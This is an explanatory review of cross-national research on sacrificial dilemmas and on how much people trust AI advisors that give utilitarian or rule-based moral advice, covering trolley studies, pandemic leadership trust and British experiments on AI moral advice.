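# Do people in different countries want AI to advise on moral trade-offs?

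## What does it mean to want an AI to make a moral trade-off?

A moral trade-off is a choice in which someone accepts a harm or wrong to some people for the sake of a greater benefit to others. People now ask AI assistants like ChatGPT and Claude about such choices. Suppose a volunteer who runs a food bank has promised her only van to an elderly man for Friday, so that he can visit his wife in hospital. Overnight, a flood cuts off thirty households, and the van could reach them with food. She asks an AI assistant whether she should break her promise.

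The assistant could tell her to send the van to the thirty households. That would be utilitarian advice, which recommends whatever has the best total consequences, even when that breaks a moral rule. Or it could tell her to keep her word. That would be rule-based (or "deontological") advice, which recommends keeping to a duty or prohibition even when breaking it would do more good. It could also list the considerations without recommending anything, or ask whether anyone else owns a van. An assistant's default stance is how it responds to a moral trade-off when the user has given no instruction about it. A company that offers the same assistant all over the world has to choose a default stance or accept whichever one results from training.

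Such requests make up a small part of what people type. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that roughly 6% of a million sampled conversations with Claude, the company's assistant, came from people asking what they should do in their own lives. Of those, 76% were about health, careers, relationships or money, and the rest were split among ethics and four other topics. These figures probably undercount moral trade-offs, because Anthropic classified each conversation by its most prominent topic. A question about moving a reluctant parent into a care home could easily be counted under health.

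### Rules, outcomes and trolleys

Psychologists usually study moral trade-offs with sacrificial dilemmas, test cases in which harming one person would save several. The best known is the trolley problem, which goes back to the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) presented it to 70,000 people as a story about a man in blue and a runaway boxcar that will kill five people on the track ahead.

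In the switch version, the man can divert the boxcar to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge version, he can save the five only by pushing a large person off a footbridge above the track, so that the person's body slows the boxcar. Both versions trade one life for five, but people find it easier to accept flipping the switch than pushing, for two reasons. First, the death on the side track is a side effect, since the five would survive even if that track were empty, whereas on the footbridge the large person's body is the means of saving them. Second, pushing takes personal force. A third version, the loop, separates the two reasons. The side track bends back towards the five, so saving them depends on the one person's body stopping the boxcar, but nobody pushes anyone.

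A utilitarian advisor recommends acting in all three. Rule-based advice is harder to predict, because some moral rules forbid killing as a means but allow it as a side effect. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, avoided this problem by giving their rule-based advisors a duty not to kill, whatever the consequences.

Sacrificial dilemmas also cover only part of what utilitarians believe. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2017) divides utilitarianism into instrumental harm, which permits harming someone for the greater good, and impartial beneficence, which gives strangers' welfare the same weight as one's own and one's family's. It introduces the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a nine-statement questionnaire that measures the two separately. One instrumental harm statement, as reproduced in *Moral responses to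 the COVID-19 crisis*, is that it is permissible to torture an innocent person if this would yield the information needed to stop a bomb from killing hundreds. One impartial beneficence statement is that a person must give up a leg if that is the only way to save someone's life in an emergency.

In the general population, accepting instrumental harm hardly predicted accepting impartial beneficence. People who accepted instrumental harm scored higher on mild psychopathic traits, while people who accepted impartial beneficence showed more empathic concern and were more religious. The two were closely related only among moral philosophers. A report that some country is "more utilitarian" therefore means little unless we know which part the researchers measured. *The German translation of the Oxford utilitarianism scale* explains that researchers can also add all nine answers into a single score.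 Two countries could then get the same score while differing on both parts.

The food bank request is broadly a case of instrumental harm, because it involves wronging one man to help thirty households. If the man were the volunteer's own father, it would also be a question of impartial beneficence.

### Advising and deciding

An AI moral advisor recommends what a person should do and leaves the decision to them. An AI decider carries out the choice itself, as a driverless car does in a crash. The volunteer's assistant is an advisor, but it would be a decider if she let it dispatch the van without asking her.

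People can oppose letting an AI make a moral decision and still welcome its advice. Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, described a child with a damaged spinal cord and an operation that could prevent paralysis but had a 5% chance of killing him. They asked 100 people who should decide. Four chose a computer system, 32 chose the doctor alone, and 64 chose the doctor after hearing the computer's recommendation. Bigman and Gray call this study relatively inconclusive, and some people may have chosen the advised doctor only because it was the compromise option. Still, the gap between 4 and 64 is wide, which is a reason not to assume that people who oppose driverless cars or robot judges also oppose advice from AI. Bigman and Gray recruited only in the United States and Canada, and they suggested that people elsewhere, such as in Japan, might be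 more accepting.

### Judging, trusting, relying and changing one's mind

Even when an AI only advises, "wanting" its advice could mean several things. The most direct way to measure it is to ask people. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) asked 695 Americans how often they sought moral advice from a chatbot, from never to once a day or more, and how interested they were in doing so. More religious people were more open to it. The statistical link ran mainly through a general habit of seeking moral advice from many people and sources. A country might therefore score high on these questions because its people often seek moral advice, even if they have no particular interest in getting it from AI. The questions also leave out what the chatbot recommends, which is central to trade-offs.

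Experiments on advice get closer, and they measure four things that discussions of the subject tend to run together.

Myers and Everett asked their British participants for their own judgment before showing them any advice. In one item, participants rated whether a character should redirect poisonous gas so that it kills one soldier and spares six patients, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 7 (definitely).

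**Trust in the advisor.** After reading the advice, participants rated how trustworthy the advisor was, again from 1 to 7.

**Willingness to rely on the advisor.** Participants rated how willing they would be to trust the same advisor on other issues. They were predicting their own behavior, and nobody in the experiment had to rely on an advisor.

To measure whether AI advice actually changes people's minds, researchers must collect judgments before and after the advice, or give opposite advice to different groups and compare their answers.

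Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, measured both trust and change of mind, and found that people can trust one adviser more than another without being swayed more by its advice. In one of their dilemmas, someone has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns it would sell for $300 online. Participants read advice to keep the promise or to take the money. ChatGPT had written all of it, but half the participants believed it came from a philosopher with a doctorate. They trusted the philosopher more than the AI when the advice was to keep the promise, but the advice shifted their answers about equally under either label.

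In a second experiment, participants judged a dilemma and then asked their own questions of an AI that the researchers had set up to be either useful or useless. The useless version told one person with idle teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions. When the AI then advised on the original dilemma, people who had seen it give useless answers changed their judgments about as much as people who had found it helpful. The average change was 18.5 points on a 100-point scale, though some of that is presumably normal variation between two answers to the same question. The dilemmas set self-interest against other people's interests, so they cannot show how much utilitarian advice changes people's judgments.

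Countries can also differ on one measure but hardly at all on another. *From OECD to India* (Agrawal, 2023) reports that Indian participants and participants from the mostly rich OECD countries differed in how much they trusted AI and human experts, but hardly differed in how much they relied on those experts' advice.

### The extra machine penalty

Utilitarian advice can also reduce trust in a human advisor. To find out whether it reduces trust in an AI more than in a human, researchers need four ratings from each country, one for each combination of advisor (human or AI) and advice (rule-based or utilitarian). The ratings below are invented and use a scale from 1 to 7.

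| Invented trust ratings | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Human, rule-based advice | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Human, utilitarian advice | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| AI, rule-based advice | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| AI, utilitarian advice | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| **Extra machine penalty** | **0.5** | **0** |

The extra machine penalty is the amount by which utilitarian advice costs an AI more trust than it costs a human:

(AI rule-based − AI utilitarian) − (human rule-based − human utilitarian)

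In country A this is (4.5 − 3.5) − (5.0 − 4.5), or 0.5. People there mark down anyone who gives utilitarian advice, but they mark down a machine twice as much as a human. In country B it is (4.4 − 3.9) − (4.0 − 3.5), or zero, because utilitarian advice lowers the rating by half a point whether a human or a machine gives it.

Country B also trusts machines more overall, with an average AI rating of 4.15 against 4.0 in country A. Overall trust is separate from the penalty: adding a full point to both AI ratings in country A would make it the more trusting country but leave its penalty at 0.5. Algorithm aversion, which means trusting a machine less than a human who says the same thing, is also separate from the penalty. It is present in country A, while country B leans the other way.

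A survey that asked only about an AI giving utilitarian advice would find trust of 3.9 in country B and 3.5 in country A, but it could not show whether the gap came from attitudes to machines, to utilitarian advice, or to the two in combination. Comparing the extra machine penalties can show whether the combination matters, since they will differ if populations differ in how they take utilitarian advice *because a machine gives it*. A developer choosing a default stance would also want to know the AI's whole loss of trust, 1.0 point in country A and 0.5 in country B, because users don't see a human giving the same advice alongside the assistant. Given what Landes and colleagues found, researchers should apply the same subtraction to changes of mind as well as to trust.

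The penalty is hard to measure precisely. It is calculated from four averages, each with its own sampling error, so comparing two countries requires eight. With about 1,000 British participants, Myers and Everett found that the corresponding effect on trust just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .059). The penalty can also be negative. In their next experiment, endorsing instrumental harm reduced trust in human advisors more than in AI advisors, after controlling for whether participants agreed with the advice.

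### How much of the variation lies between countries

Two countries can have different average answers even when most of the disagreement is among people within each country. The between-country share, which statisticians call the intraclass correlation, is the percentage of all variation in answers that lies between countries rather than between people in the same country. It would be 100% if everyone agreed with their compatriots but countries differed, and zero if every country had the same average.

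In another invented case, trust ratings within each country have a standard deviation of 1.5 points around the national average, and the national averages have a standard deviation of 0.5. The variances are the squares of these figures, 2.25 and 0.25, so the between-country share is 0.25 out of 2.5, or 10%. Two random people from the same country would typically differ by about 2.1 points, and two from different countries by about 2.2. An assistant could therefore infer very little about a user's trust rating from their country alone.

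A large survey can find a statistically significant difference between countries even when the share is 1%. A small share doesn't make the averages irrelevant, because a half-point difference across a whole population involves many people. The share also describes individual ratings, while the extra machine penalty often can't be calculated for individuals. Myers and Everett showed each participant only human advisors or only AI advisors, so the penalty in their data can be calculated only for groups.

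### What each kind of study measures

Most of the international evidence comes from dilemma surveys, driverless car studies and opinion polls. Dilemma surveys record people's own judgments. Awad and colleagues, for example, asked "What should the man in blue do?" about a story with no machine or advisor. Driverless car studies also record people's own judgments, but about how an AI decider should behave. The main example is the Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose whom a car should spare in a crash. Most poll questions are about trust in AI or willingness to use it, and don't include a trade-off. In *Who lets AI take over?*, for instance, Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues (2026) analysed how willing 30,994 people in 35 countries were to delegate socially important roles to AI, which is closer to accepting a decider than to wanting advice.

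Measuring the extra penalty for machines requires experiments that vary both the advisor and the advice, and comparing countries requires repeating the experiment in each. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) summarises a study in which 6,896 people in 12 countries trusted AI advisors less than human ones but still tended to move their judgments towards the AI's advice.

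## Do populations differ over sacrificing one person to save several?

People in some countries might reject utilitarian advice from an AI because they reject utilitarian answers from anyone. So before comparing reactions to AI advice, it helps to know how much countries differ over sacrificing one person to save several when no AI is involved. Surveys have found fairly consistently that people in different countries agree on which sacrifices are easier to accept but disagree on how acceptable each one is.

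### Which sacrifices people find easier to accept

Awad and colleagues presented the switch, loop and footbridge versions of the trolley problem to visitors to the Moral Machine website, in ten languages. On average across the 42 countries, 81% of participants said a bystander should flip the switch, 72% said he should divert the trolley onto the loop, and 51% said he should push the large person off the footbridge. Support followed that order in every country.

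Many Labs 2, an earlier project in 19 countries, found slightly more support for the loop than for the switch in two countries. That was probably noise, since Awad and colleagues report that the typical sample in those two countries was 39 people per version.

The drop in support from switch to loop is small, and it varied less among countries with larger samples. The drop from loop to footbridge is about twice as large, and it varied more among countries with larger samples. Large samples reduce chance differences, so the size of this second drop probably does differ by country, although people everywhere are more reluctant to push someone than to divert the trolley.

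The participants were an unusual group of volunteers. Of the about 20,000 who filled in an optional survey about themselves, three quarters were men, three quarters were under 32, and 73% had a college education. Young, educated internet users in different countries may resemble each other more than their compatriots do, so the shared order needs support from other samples.

In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) repeated a set of American experiments in 45 countries across every inhabited continent, grouping the countries into Eastern, Southern and Western clusters. Participants rated how acceptable a sacrifice was, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable), in a trolley dilemma and in a similar one about a speedboat. The trolley analysis covered 3,984 people, or 9,844 including those who already knew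 the problem.

Their experiments separated the effects of using personal force and of intending the victim's death as a means. In the loop case, the person acting intends the death but uses no personal force. Someone who knocks a bystander off a footbridge while running to reach a switch would be using force without intending the death.

Personal force made the sacrifice less acceptable in all three clusters. In the Western cluster, the effect of force also depended on whether the agent was using the victim as a means. The evidence for this interaction in the Eastern and Southern clusters was inconclusive and changed with the rules for excluding participants. The interaction may be weaker there, or the samples may have been too small to show it. But people in all 45 countries accepted sacrifice more readily in the switch case than in the footbridge case, according to *Beyond Trolleyology*,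 a review of dilemma research.

### How acceptable each sacrifice is

The percentages vary between countries much more than the order does. A Max Planck Institute for Human Development press release on idw, a German science news service, gives several figures from the 42-country study. In the switch case, 82% of German participants would sacrifice the one person, and most Western countries were close to that. In China, 58% would. Countries differed more in the footbridge case, where 66% of participants in Vietnam, 49% in Germany and 32% in China were willing to push.

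China's low figures match older work. Ahlenius and Tännsjö (2012) surveyed large random samples in the United States, Russia and China. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (Jiang and Harvey, 2025) quotes the survey's results for Americans and Chinese people, and the table shows these alongside the website figures.

| Percentage who would act | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
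| Germany, website volunteers | 82 | 49 |
| China, website volunteers | 58 | 32 |
| United States, random sample | 81 | 39 |
| China, random sample | 52 | 22 |

The gap between China and the Western country in the switch case is 24 points among the volunteers and 29 points in the random samples. In the footbridge case, it is 17 points in both. The two comparisons use different Western countries, but such different ways of finding participants would be unlikely to produce such similar gaps by chance. Another study found Chinese participants less willing than British ones to flip the switch.

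Other national differences are less consistent across studies. Arutyunova, Alexandrov and Hauser (2016), in *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments*, compared Russians with a mixed group of Americans, Canadians and Britons and found the Russians less willing to sacrifice one person in all three versions. The larger survey by Ahlenius and Tännsjö found no such gap between Russians and Americans.

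The Chinese results also don't generalize to Asia as a whole. Awad and colleagues found that the United States is among the Western countries most willing to sacrifice one person to save several, while China and Japan are among the least willing in Asia. Many researchers compared only these countries, which are near the extremes of their regions. Asian countries vary more than Western countries do, and in the footbridge case, Vietnamese participants were more willing than Germans to push the person.

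Even for the widest of these gaps, most of the disagreement is within countries. In the footbridge case, 66% of Vietnamese participants and 32% of Chinese participants endorsed the sacrifice. If equal numbers from each country answered, the difference between the countries would account for about 12% of the variation in answers. Two randomly chosen Chinese participants would disagree 44% of the time, compared with 56% for a Chinese and a Vietnamese participant. For Germany and China in the switch case, the difference between countries would account for about 7% of the variation.

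### Why people in some countries accept less sacrifice

Awad and colleagues favour an explanation based on relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones. Where it is low, people keep the same friends and associates for life and have few chances to replace them.

Their argument starts with reputation. In earlier experiments, people trusted someone less, and were less likely to choose them as a partner, after learning that they would sacrifice one person to save several. Saying "push him" can therefore harm a person's reputation. This harm matters more to people who can't easily replace the friends they put off, so people in low-mobility societies should tend to be more careful about giving such an answer. Over time, the pressure might change what they believe as well as what they say, until they find it hard even to consider sacrificing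 one person to save several.

In the 23 countries with relational mobility scores, the scores correlated with willingness to sacrifice at 0.67 for the switch, 0.56 for the loop and 0.64 for the footbridge. These correlations are strong for this kind of research, and they mean that 31% to 45% of the variation among national averages is associated with relational mobility. The relationship held after controlling for individualism, national income and religiosity. But 23 countries is a small number, and the 95% confidence interval for the switch correlation runs from 0.36 to 0.85.

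The pattern also came mostly from Asian countries. Among them the correlation for the switch was 0.95, but the reported statistics imply that this group contained only six countries. Countries outside Asia mostly clustered at the high end of both measures. The Asian societies differ in many ways besides how easily people change friends, and any of those differences could explain the pattern. Iyad Rahwan, one of the study's authors, said in the idw release that it was too early to draw a clear causal link.

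Two assumptions in the argument also needed testing. One is that endorsing sacrifice damages a person's reputation in low-mobility societies too, since the earlier experiments came from Western countries. The title of *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* suggests that the effect may have limits even there. The other assumption is that people in high-mobility societies have less to lose. They may instead have more to lose, because people who can choose freely among partners may compete harder to look trustworthy. The correlation counts against that alternative, as does *Partner choice does not predict prosociality across countries*, which tested the related idea that people in high-mobility societies are more helpful and cooperative.

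Jiang and Harvey came closer to testing the reputational explanation directly. They asked 94 English and 94 Chinese participants how likely they would be to act in switch and footbridge cases, and how many people out of 100 would find acting morally acceptable. The two groups gave similar estimates of what others would accept, but the Chinese participants were less likely to say they would act themselves. Jiang and Harvey suggest that Chinese participants gave more weight to the people who would disapprove, but they call this speculative.

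A simpler reading is that the Chinese participants believed they had no right to intervene, which a person can believe without caring what anyone else thinks. Chinese participants in an earlier study that Jiang and Harvey discuss gave this reason most often for leaving the switch alone. The English and Chinese samples also differed in average age (40 and 27), and the overall difference in their responses just missed statistical significance (p = .075). The gap was clearest in the switch case. Jiang and Harvey found no reliable difference in the footbridge case, though samples of this size could miss a modest one.

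Half of their dilemmas replaced death with severe injuries that had no life-changing consequences, and this made no detectable difference to the answers in either country. Trolley results may therefore carry over better than one would expect to the milder harms that everyday advice usually involves, at least when those harms are physical.

Collectivism, the tendency to put group ties and duties ahead of individual wishes, is the more familiar explanation for differences between East and West. Bago and colleagues found no strong association between it and judgments of the dilemmas, but the problem may lie more with the questionnaires than with the idea. Talhelm, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *How a misunderstanding knocked 30 years of collectivism research off course*, describe a review of 76 studies in which standard surveys showed no reliable difference in collectivism between East Asia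 and the West. They argue that researchers had confused general warmth towards other people with duties in close relationships. If a scale doesn't detect a difference between Japan and the United States, its failure to predict trolley judgments is weak evidence that duties to family and friends don't affect them. Talhelm and colleagues have developed a scale built around such duties, which might do better, but its link with sacrificial dilemmas has yet to be tested.

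Evidence from small farming societies casts doubt on any single explanation. PsyPost (2021), a psychology news site, reported a comparison of Canadians with the Yali, who live in a remote part of Papua in Indonesia. Participants considered a falling tree that would kill five people unless someone pushed it onto one other person. The odds that a Yali participant would push the tree were 73% lower than for a Canadian. If 80% of Canadians would push it, for example, about 52% of Yali would. Michał Białek, one of the researchers, said that for the Yali, consistency with universal rules matters far more than an act's direct outcome.

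But *Small-scale utilitarianism* found high acceptance of utilitarian solutions among people in Nicaragua who also live by small-scale farming. Both communities are small and presumably offer few new friends and partners, so low relational mobility would predict that both are reluctant to sacrifice one person to save several. Either the two communities differ in mobility more than their way of life suggests, or something else strongly influences the answers.

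### Trusting people who make the trade-off

What people think is right is a separate question from whom they trust. *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis* (Everett, Colombatto and colleagues, 2021) is the largest international study of whom people trust on moral dilemmas, and it used real controversies instead of trolley problems. It recruited 24,809 people in 22 countries in late 2020, with samples roughly representative by age and gender. Participants read what a leader had said about one of five pandemic dilemmas.

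Three of the dilemmas concerned instrumental harm: whether to give scarce ventilators to younger patients first, whether to consider lifting a lockdown despite the risk to vulnerable people, and whether to make everyone carry a contact-tracing device. On ventilators, the utilitarian leader wanted to prioritize the patients with the best chance of a long and healthy life, while the other leader said everyone had the same right to treatment. The remaining two dilemmas concerned impartial beneficence: whether a country should send medicine or protective equipment wherever it would do the most good, or keep it for its own citizens.

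Participants then rated how trustworthy the leader was and how likely they would be to trust the leader's advice on other issues. Myers and Everett later asked much the same questions about AI advisors. The ratings combine both answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Average trust in the leader | Utilitarian | Non-utilitarian | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental harm | 3.35 | 4.95 | −1.60 |
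| Impartial beneficence | 4.51 | 3.98 | +0.53 |

Endorsing instrumental harm, one half of utilitarianism, lowered trust in a leader by 1.6 points, while endorsing impartial beneficence, the other half, raised it by about half a point. The analysis controlled for participants' own views on each policy, so disagreement with the leader doesn't fully explain these differences.

The researchers also had participants vote for one of two leaders to control a group's donation to UNICEF. Participants knew that the winner could keep some of the money. The probability of choosing the utilitarian leader was 21% in the instrumental harm dilemmas. It was 50% in the impartial beneficence dilemmas, so the advantage that impartial leaders had in the ratings disappeared when people voted. The voting evidence is weaker than the ratings because nearly half of the participants failed a comprehension check, and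 a preplanned alternative statistical model missed the researchers' threshold for significance.

Everett and colleagues found the pattern in all five dilemmas and describe it as robust across countries, though its size varied. The impartial beneficence effect minus the instrumental harm effect was about 2.1 points across all 22 countries, but about 1.1 in the five that already had mandatory contact tracing (China, India, Israel, Singapore and South Korea). This may be partly because a leader defending compulsory tracing there was defending existing policy. Leaving out the tracing dilemma raised the difference in those countries to about 1.6, still below the overall result.

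This supports the first assumption of the relational mobility argument, because leaders who accept instrumental harm lose trust well beyond the West. It doesn't support the idea that they lose more trust where relationships are harder to replace, since the five countries with the smaller effect are all in Asia, the region with the lowest relational mobility scores. However, a national leader differs from a friend, and the study wasn't designed to test this idea.

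The 1.6-point loss estimates how much trust a human adviser loses for giving this advice. The extra penalty for machines is whatever an AI loses beyond that, so an AI that lost 1.6 points for the same advice would face no extra penalty.

### Family, foreigners and forests

People's own sense of obligation looks quite different from the impartial beneficence that the trust ratings might suggest people around the world favour. *Does a forest matter more than a foreigner?* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which Işıl Ayça Akkuş, Bastian Jaeger and colleagues asked 6,561 university students from 41 cultural groups to place 30 people, animals and other entities in four rings. The rings were scored from 3, for a strong personal obligation to look after the entity's welfare, down to 0, for no moral concern.

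Earlier American research found that people typically ranked family and friends highest in moral concern, then members of their own community, with foreign citizens and political opponents, animals and ecosystems further down, and violent criminals last. An earlier version of the new paper, *Exploring cultural and individual differences in the hierarchy of moral concern*, reports that 11 of these 13 rankings held on average across the 41 groups. Countries culturally closer to the United States had rankings more similar to the American one.

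The ranking of family and friends above other members of the community was among the more stable results. The average student puts a close friend and a foreign citizen in different rings, which strict impartial beneficence would not allow. Groups disagreed most about the outer rings. Only 21 of the 41 groups placed foreign citizens and political opponents above coral reefs and old-growth forests.

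This conflicts with the pandemic results less than it seems to, because people can feel more obliged to their own family and still want a leader to share medicine fairly. They expect different things of someone in public office. An AI moral advisor doesn't fit either role neatly, since it advises each person privately but serves millions. The study also measured how obliged people felt, without making them choose whom to help. Someone who put a sister in the innermost ring and a foreigner in the next one hasn't said whether they would let the sister go without medicine so that five foreigners could have it. The participants were students with an average age of 21.6, who may be more alike across countries than their parents are.

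Nationality also explains only a little of how individuals value nature compared with human outsiders. *Cross-national insights into moral expansiveness* (2025) examined this using student data and nationally representative surveys of 640,178 people. National characteristics explained 5% to 7% of the variation in how much moral worth people assigned, even though countries disagree more about this part of the moral hierarchy than any other.

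### Agreeing on the order without agreeing on the answer

Countries can differ more than their shared ranking of the cases suggests. Suppose an advisor always recommended what most people in the user's country would choose. Based on the 42-country study, it would recommend flipping the switch in both Germany and China. People in Germany, China and Vietnam all find pushing someone off the footbridge harder to accept than flipping the switch, but the advisor would recommend pushing in Vietnam and not in China. In Germany, the figure for pushing was 49%, so the next survey could change the recommendation.

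An AI advisor can therefore use this order almost anywhere to judge which of two sacrifices is harder to justify. But countries differ on which sacrifices are acceptable, and the order doesn't settle that. Matching each country's majority view would still leave most disagreement unresolved, because most of it is between people in the same country. For example, if the advisor told Chinese users to flip the switch, 42% would think that was wrong, assuming they resembled the people surveyed.

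## How do people respond when an AI gives utilitarian advice?

An AI that recommends instrumental harm might lose more trust than the leaders in the pandemic study did if people find such advice especially chilling from a machine, or less if they expect it from one. Experiments in Britain have not found that AI advisors lose more trust than human advisors for recommending such harm, and one result suggests they lose less. People there trust AI advisors less than human ones whatever the advice is, yet in several experiments AI advice changed people's judgments about as much as human advice did.

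### Advice to kill one person to save several

Myers and Everett ran four experiments with 2,604 UK residents recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In the first, 1,008 participants each read two sacrificial dilemmas.

In one of the two dilemmas, the victim's death was the means of saving the others. Some participants read about a man who could smother a crying baby so that enemy soldiers wouldn't find the people hiding in a cellar. Others read about someone who could crash into a motorcyclist to prevent a pile-up that would kill many more people. In the other dilemma, the death was a side effect. Participants read either the poisonous gas case described earlier or one about a damaged submarine, where someone could move oxygen away from one unconscious person to a level with more people.

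Each participant saw either two human advisors or two AI advisors. One recommended the sacrifice and the other opposed it. The utilitarian advisor appealed to "the greater good" and said that killing the one person would have better consequences overall. The rule-based advisor said that "killing people is just wrong" and that the duty not to kill holds even when killing has good consequences. Human and AI advisors used the same wording, so differences in trust between them could not come from the quality of their arguments.

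Participants trusted the AI advisors less than the human ones and were less willing to rely on them for other issues. They also said they would blame someone more for following an AI's advice. They showed algorithm aversion but not outright distrust, because they still tended to rate the AI advisors above the midpoint of the scale.

Utilitarian advisors lost trust when the death was a means and gained some when it was a side effect. Much of this difference reflected how far participants agreed with the advice, as 70% favoured the sacrifice in the side-effect cases, compared with 42% in the others. When Myers and Everett controlled for this agreement, participants trusted utilitarian advisors slightly less than non-utilitarian ones in both kinds of dilemma. The published coefficients suggest that this came mainly from participants who disagreed with the advice. They trusted an advisor less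 for recommending a killing they opposed than for opposing one they favoured.

The uncontrolled result probably matters more to a company that runs an assistant, since the assistant usually doesn't know what the user thinks. In that result, trust was lower when the AI recommended the sacrifice in the baby and motorcyclist cases, but not in the gas and submarine cases.

Neither analysis shows an extra penalty for machines that give utilitarian advice. The trust result mentioned earlier narrowly missed significance (p = .059), but the signs of the coefficients imply that utilitarian advice reduced trust in human advisors slightly more than in AI advisors. The result for willingness to rely was further from significance (p = .231). The data show two separate penalties. People rated advisors lower for being an AI, and they rated both humans and AIs lower for recommending certain killings. Myers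 and Everett write in their abstract that aversion to AI advisors is "particularly the case" when advisors give utilitarian advice, which readers could easily take to mean that the two penalties compound each other.

An earlier experiment by Young and Monroe (2019), which Myers and Everett discuss, found a similar result for AI deciders. The dilemma was like the switch case but involved a driverless car. People trusted humans more than the AI. They also trusted deciders who made the sacrifice more than those who refused, and this preference was no stronger or weaker for the AI than for humans.

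### Advice to put strangers first

In their second experiment, with 1,030 people, Myers and Everett kept the baby and motorcyclist cases and replaced the other two with dilemmas about impartial beneficence. In one, Janet, an engineer, has planned to spend a week rebuilding houses for a charity, but her mother is lonely and stuck at home after an operation. In the other, Simon has saved money to donate and can either give it to an effective charity that fights malaria abroad or help a child at his son's school get a guide dog. These dilemmas are much closer to what someone might ask an assistant than trolley dilemmas are.

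Participants liked the utilitarian option least in the dilemmas about helping strangers. Only 22% favoured helping the greater number of strangers, while 45% favoured killing the baby or the motorcyclist in the other dilemmas. Advisors who gave utilitarian advice lost a similar amount of trust in both kinds of dilemma.

The reasons for the distrust seem to differ, however. Controlling for agreement with the advice removed the effect in the cases about strangers, so participants apparently distrusted those advisors because they thought the advice was wrong. In the killing cases, some distrust remained after this adjustment.

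Political leaders in the pandemic study gained about half a point of trust for endorsing impartial beneficence, but in Myers and Everett's study neither human nor AI advisors gained any trust for doing so. People may want impartiality from someone who governs a country but not from someone advising a daughter about her mother. The dilemmas also differ, since sending medical equipment abroad doesn't require anyone to neglect a parent. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that users will trust an AI more for being impartial just because the AI serves everyone.

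The second experiment also gives the clearest evidence against an extra machine penalty. Before adjustment, utilitarian advice reduced trust in humans and AIs by about the same amount (p = .129 for the difference). As mentioned earlier, AIs lost less trust than humans once Myers and Everett controlled for agreement (p = .019). That result came from one of many statistical tests and needs repeating, but surprise is a plausible explanation. Participants found utilitarian advice less surprising from an AI and rule-based advice less surprising from a human, and the more the advice surprised them, the less they trusted the advisor. Malle and colleagues found in 2015 that people blamed a robot less than a human for a utilitarian choice, perhaps for the same reason.

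Myers and Everett suggest that an AI could mention options that a human adviser may avoid, such as breaking a promise in order to help more people. Merely raising such an option makes a human adviser look bad, and an AI may have less to lose from that. This is an argument for including the utilitarian option among the considerations, not for recommending it.

### Why people trust AI advisors less

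One explanation is that people think AI has no inner experience. Bigman and Gray linked opposition to AI deciders to this belief, and Myers and Everett cite their work, but none of the four British experiments measured what participants thought an AI could feel. If the explanation were right, we would most naturally expect an extra penalty for machines. In earlier research, people were less distrustful of a human who chose the utilitarian option if that person said the choice had been very difficult, presumably because the difficulty showed some concern for the victim. People who believe a machine feels nothing couldn't be reassured by it in this way. The experiments found no extra penalty, which counts against the explanation, but only weakly, because the human advisors didn't express any difficulty either.

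Another explanation is that AI seems unpredictable. Myers and Everett tested this in two smaller experiments by showing people several advisors without saying which were human. The first, with 189 participants, used three versions of the crying baby case. In one, the man would use a pillow instead of his hand, which shouldn't matter morally. In another, he would save 100 people instead of five, which might. One advisor opposed the killing every time, one changed its answer only when 100 people would be saved, and one only when the man would use a pillow.

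Participants most trusted the advisor who always opposed the killing and least trusted the one swayed by the pillow. When told afterwards that at least one of the three advisors was an AI, they thought it was most likely the one swayed by the pillow. None of the three was consistently utilitarian, so participants couldn't pick a utilitarian advisor as the AI, which limits how far this result supports the idea that people see AI as erratic. Most participants also thought the killing was wrong even to save 100 people, so the advisor meant to seem sensitive to what mattered may have just seemed mistaken.

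The second of these experiments, with 377 people, fixed both problems. In its dilemma, an armed man will blow up an office building unless an employee called James kills a random colleague. The irrelevant change replaced James with Julie, and the relevant one raised the number of people saved from five to about 1,000. The experiment also added a fourth advisor, who recommended the killing in every version. When asked which of the four was most likely to be an AI, 48.5% of participants picked this advisor, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The most common choice for the advisor most likely to be human, at 38%, was the one who always opposed the killing. So people seem to expect an AI to be consistently utilitarian more than they expect it to be erratic.

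Myers and Everett's ratings only partly support their conclusion that consistency makes people trust an advisor more. Participants again had the least trust in the advisor who changed its answer for an irrelevant reason, so arbitrary changes seem to reduce trust. But they didn't trust the consistently utilitarian advisor reliably more than the one who changed its answer when 1,000 lives were at stake (p = .125), and they trusted it much less than the one who always refused to kill. Consistency therefore helped little unless the advisor consistently opposed killing. Neither experiment can show whether people trust a utilitarian advisor even less when it is an AI, because participants rated trust before they learned that any of the advisors might be one.

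The explanation with the most direct support is that people treat good advice from an AI as a fluke. In their first two experiments, Myers and Everett asked participants whether they expected the advisor to agree with them on a different moral problem. Agreeing with a human raised that expectation more than agreeing with an AI did, and people who expected future agreement also trusted the advisor more. However, this link between expected agreement and trust is a correlation, and participants answered the question about future agreement last, so people who already distrusted the AI may have predicted disagreement because of that distrust.

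Of these explanations, only the expectation that AI will be utilitarian concerns utilitarian advice in particular, and it could have opposite effects. It may make people wary of AI advisers in general, since most people don't want a stubbornly utilitarian adviser. It may also soften their reaction when an AI does give utilitarian advice, because they expected it.

### Do people follow advice from an AI they distrust?

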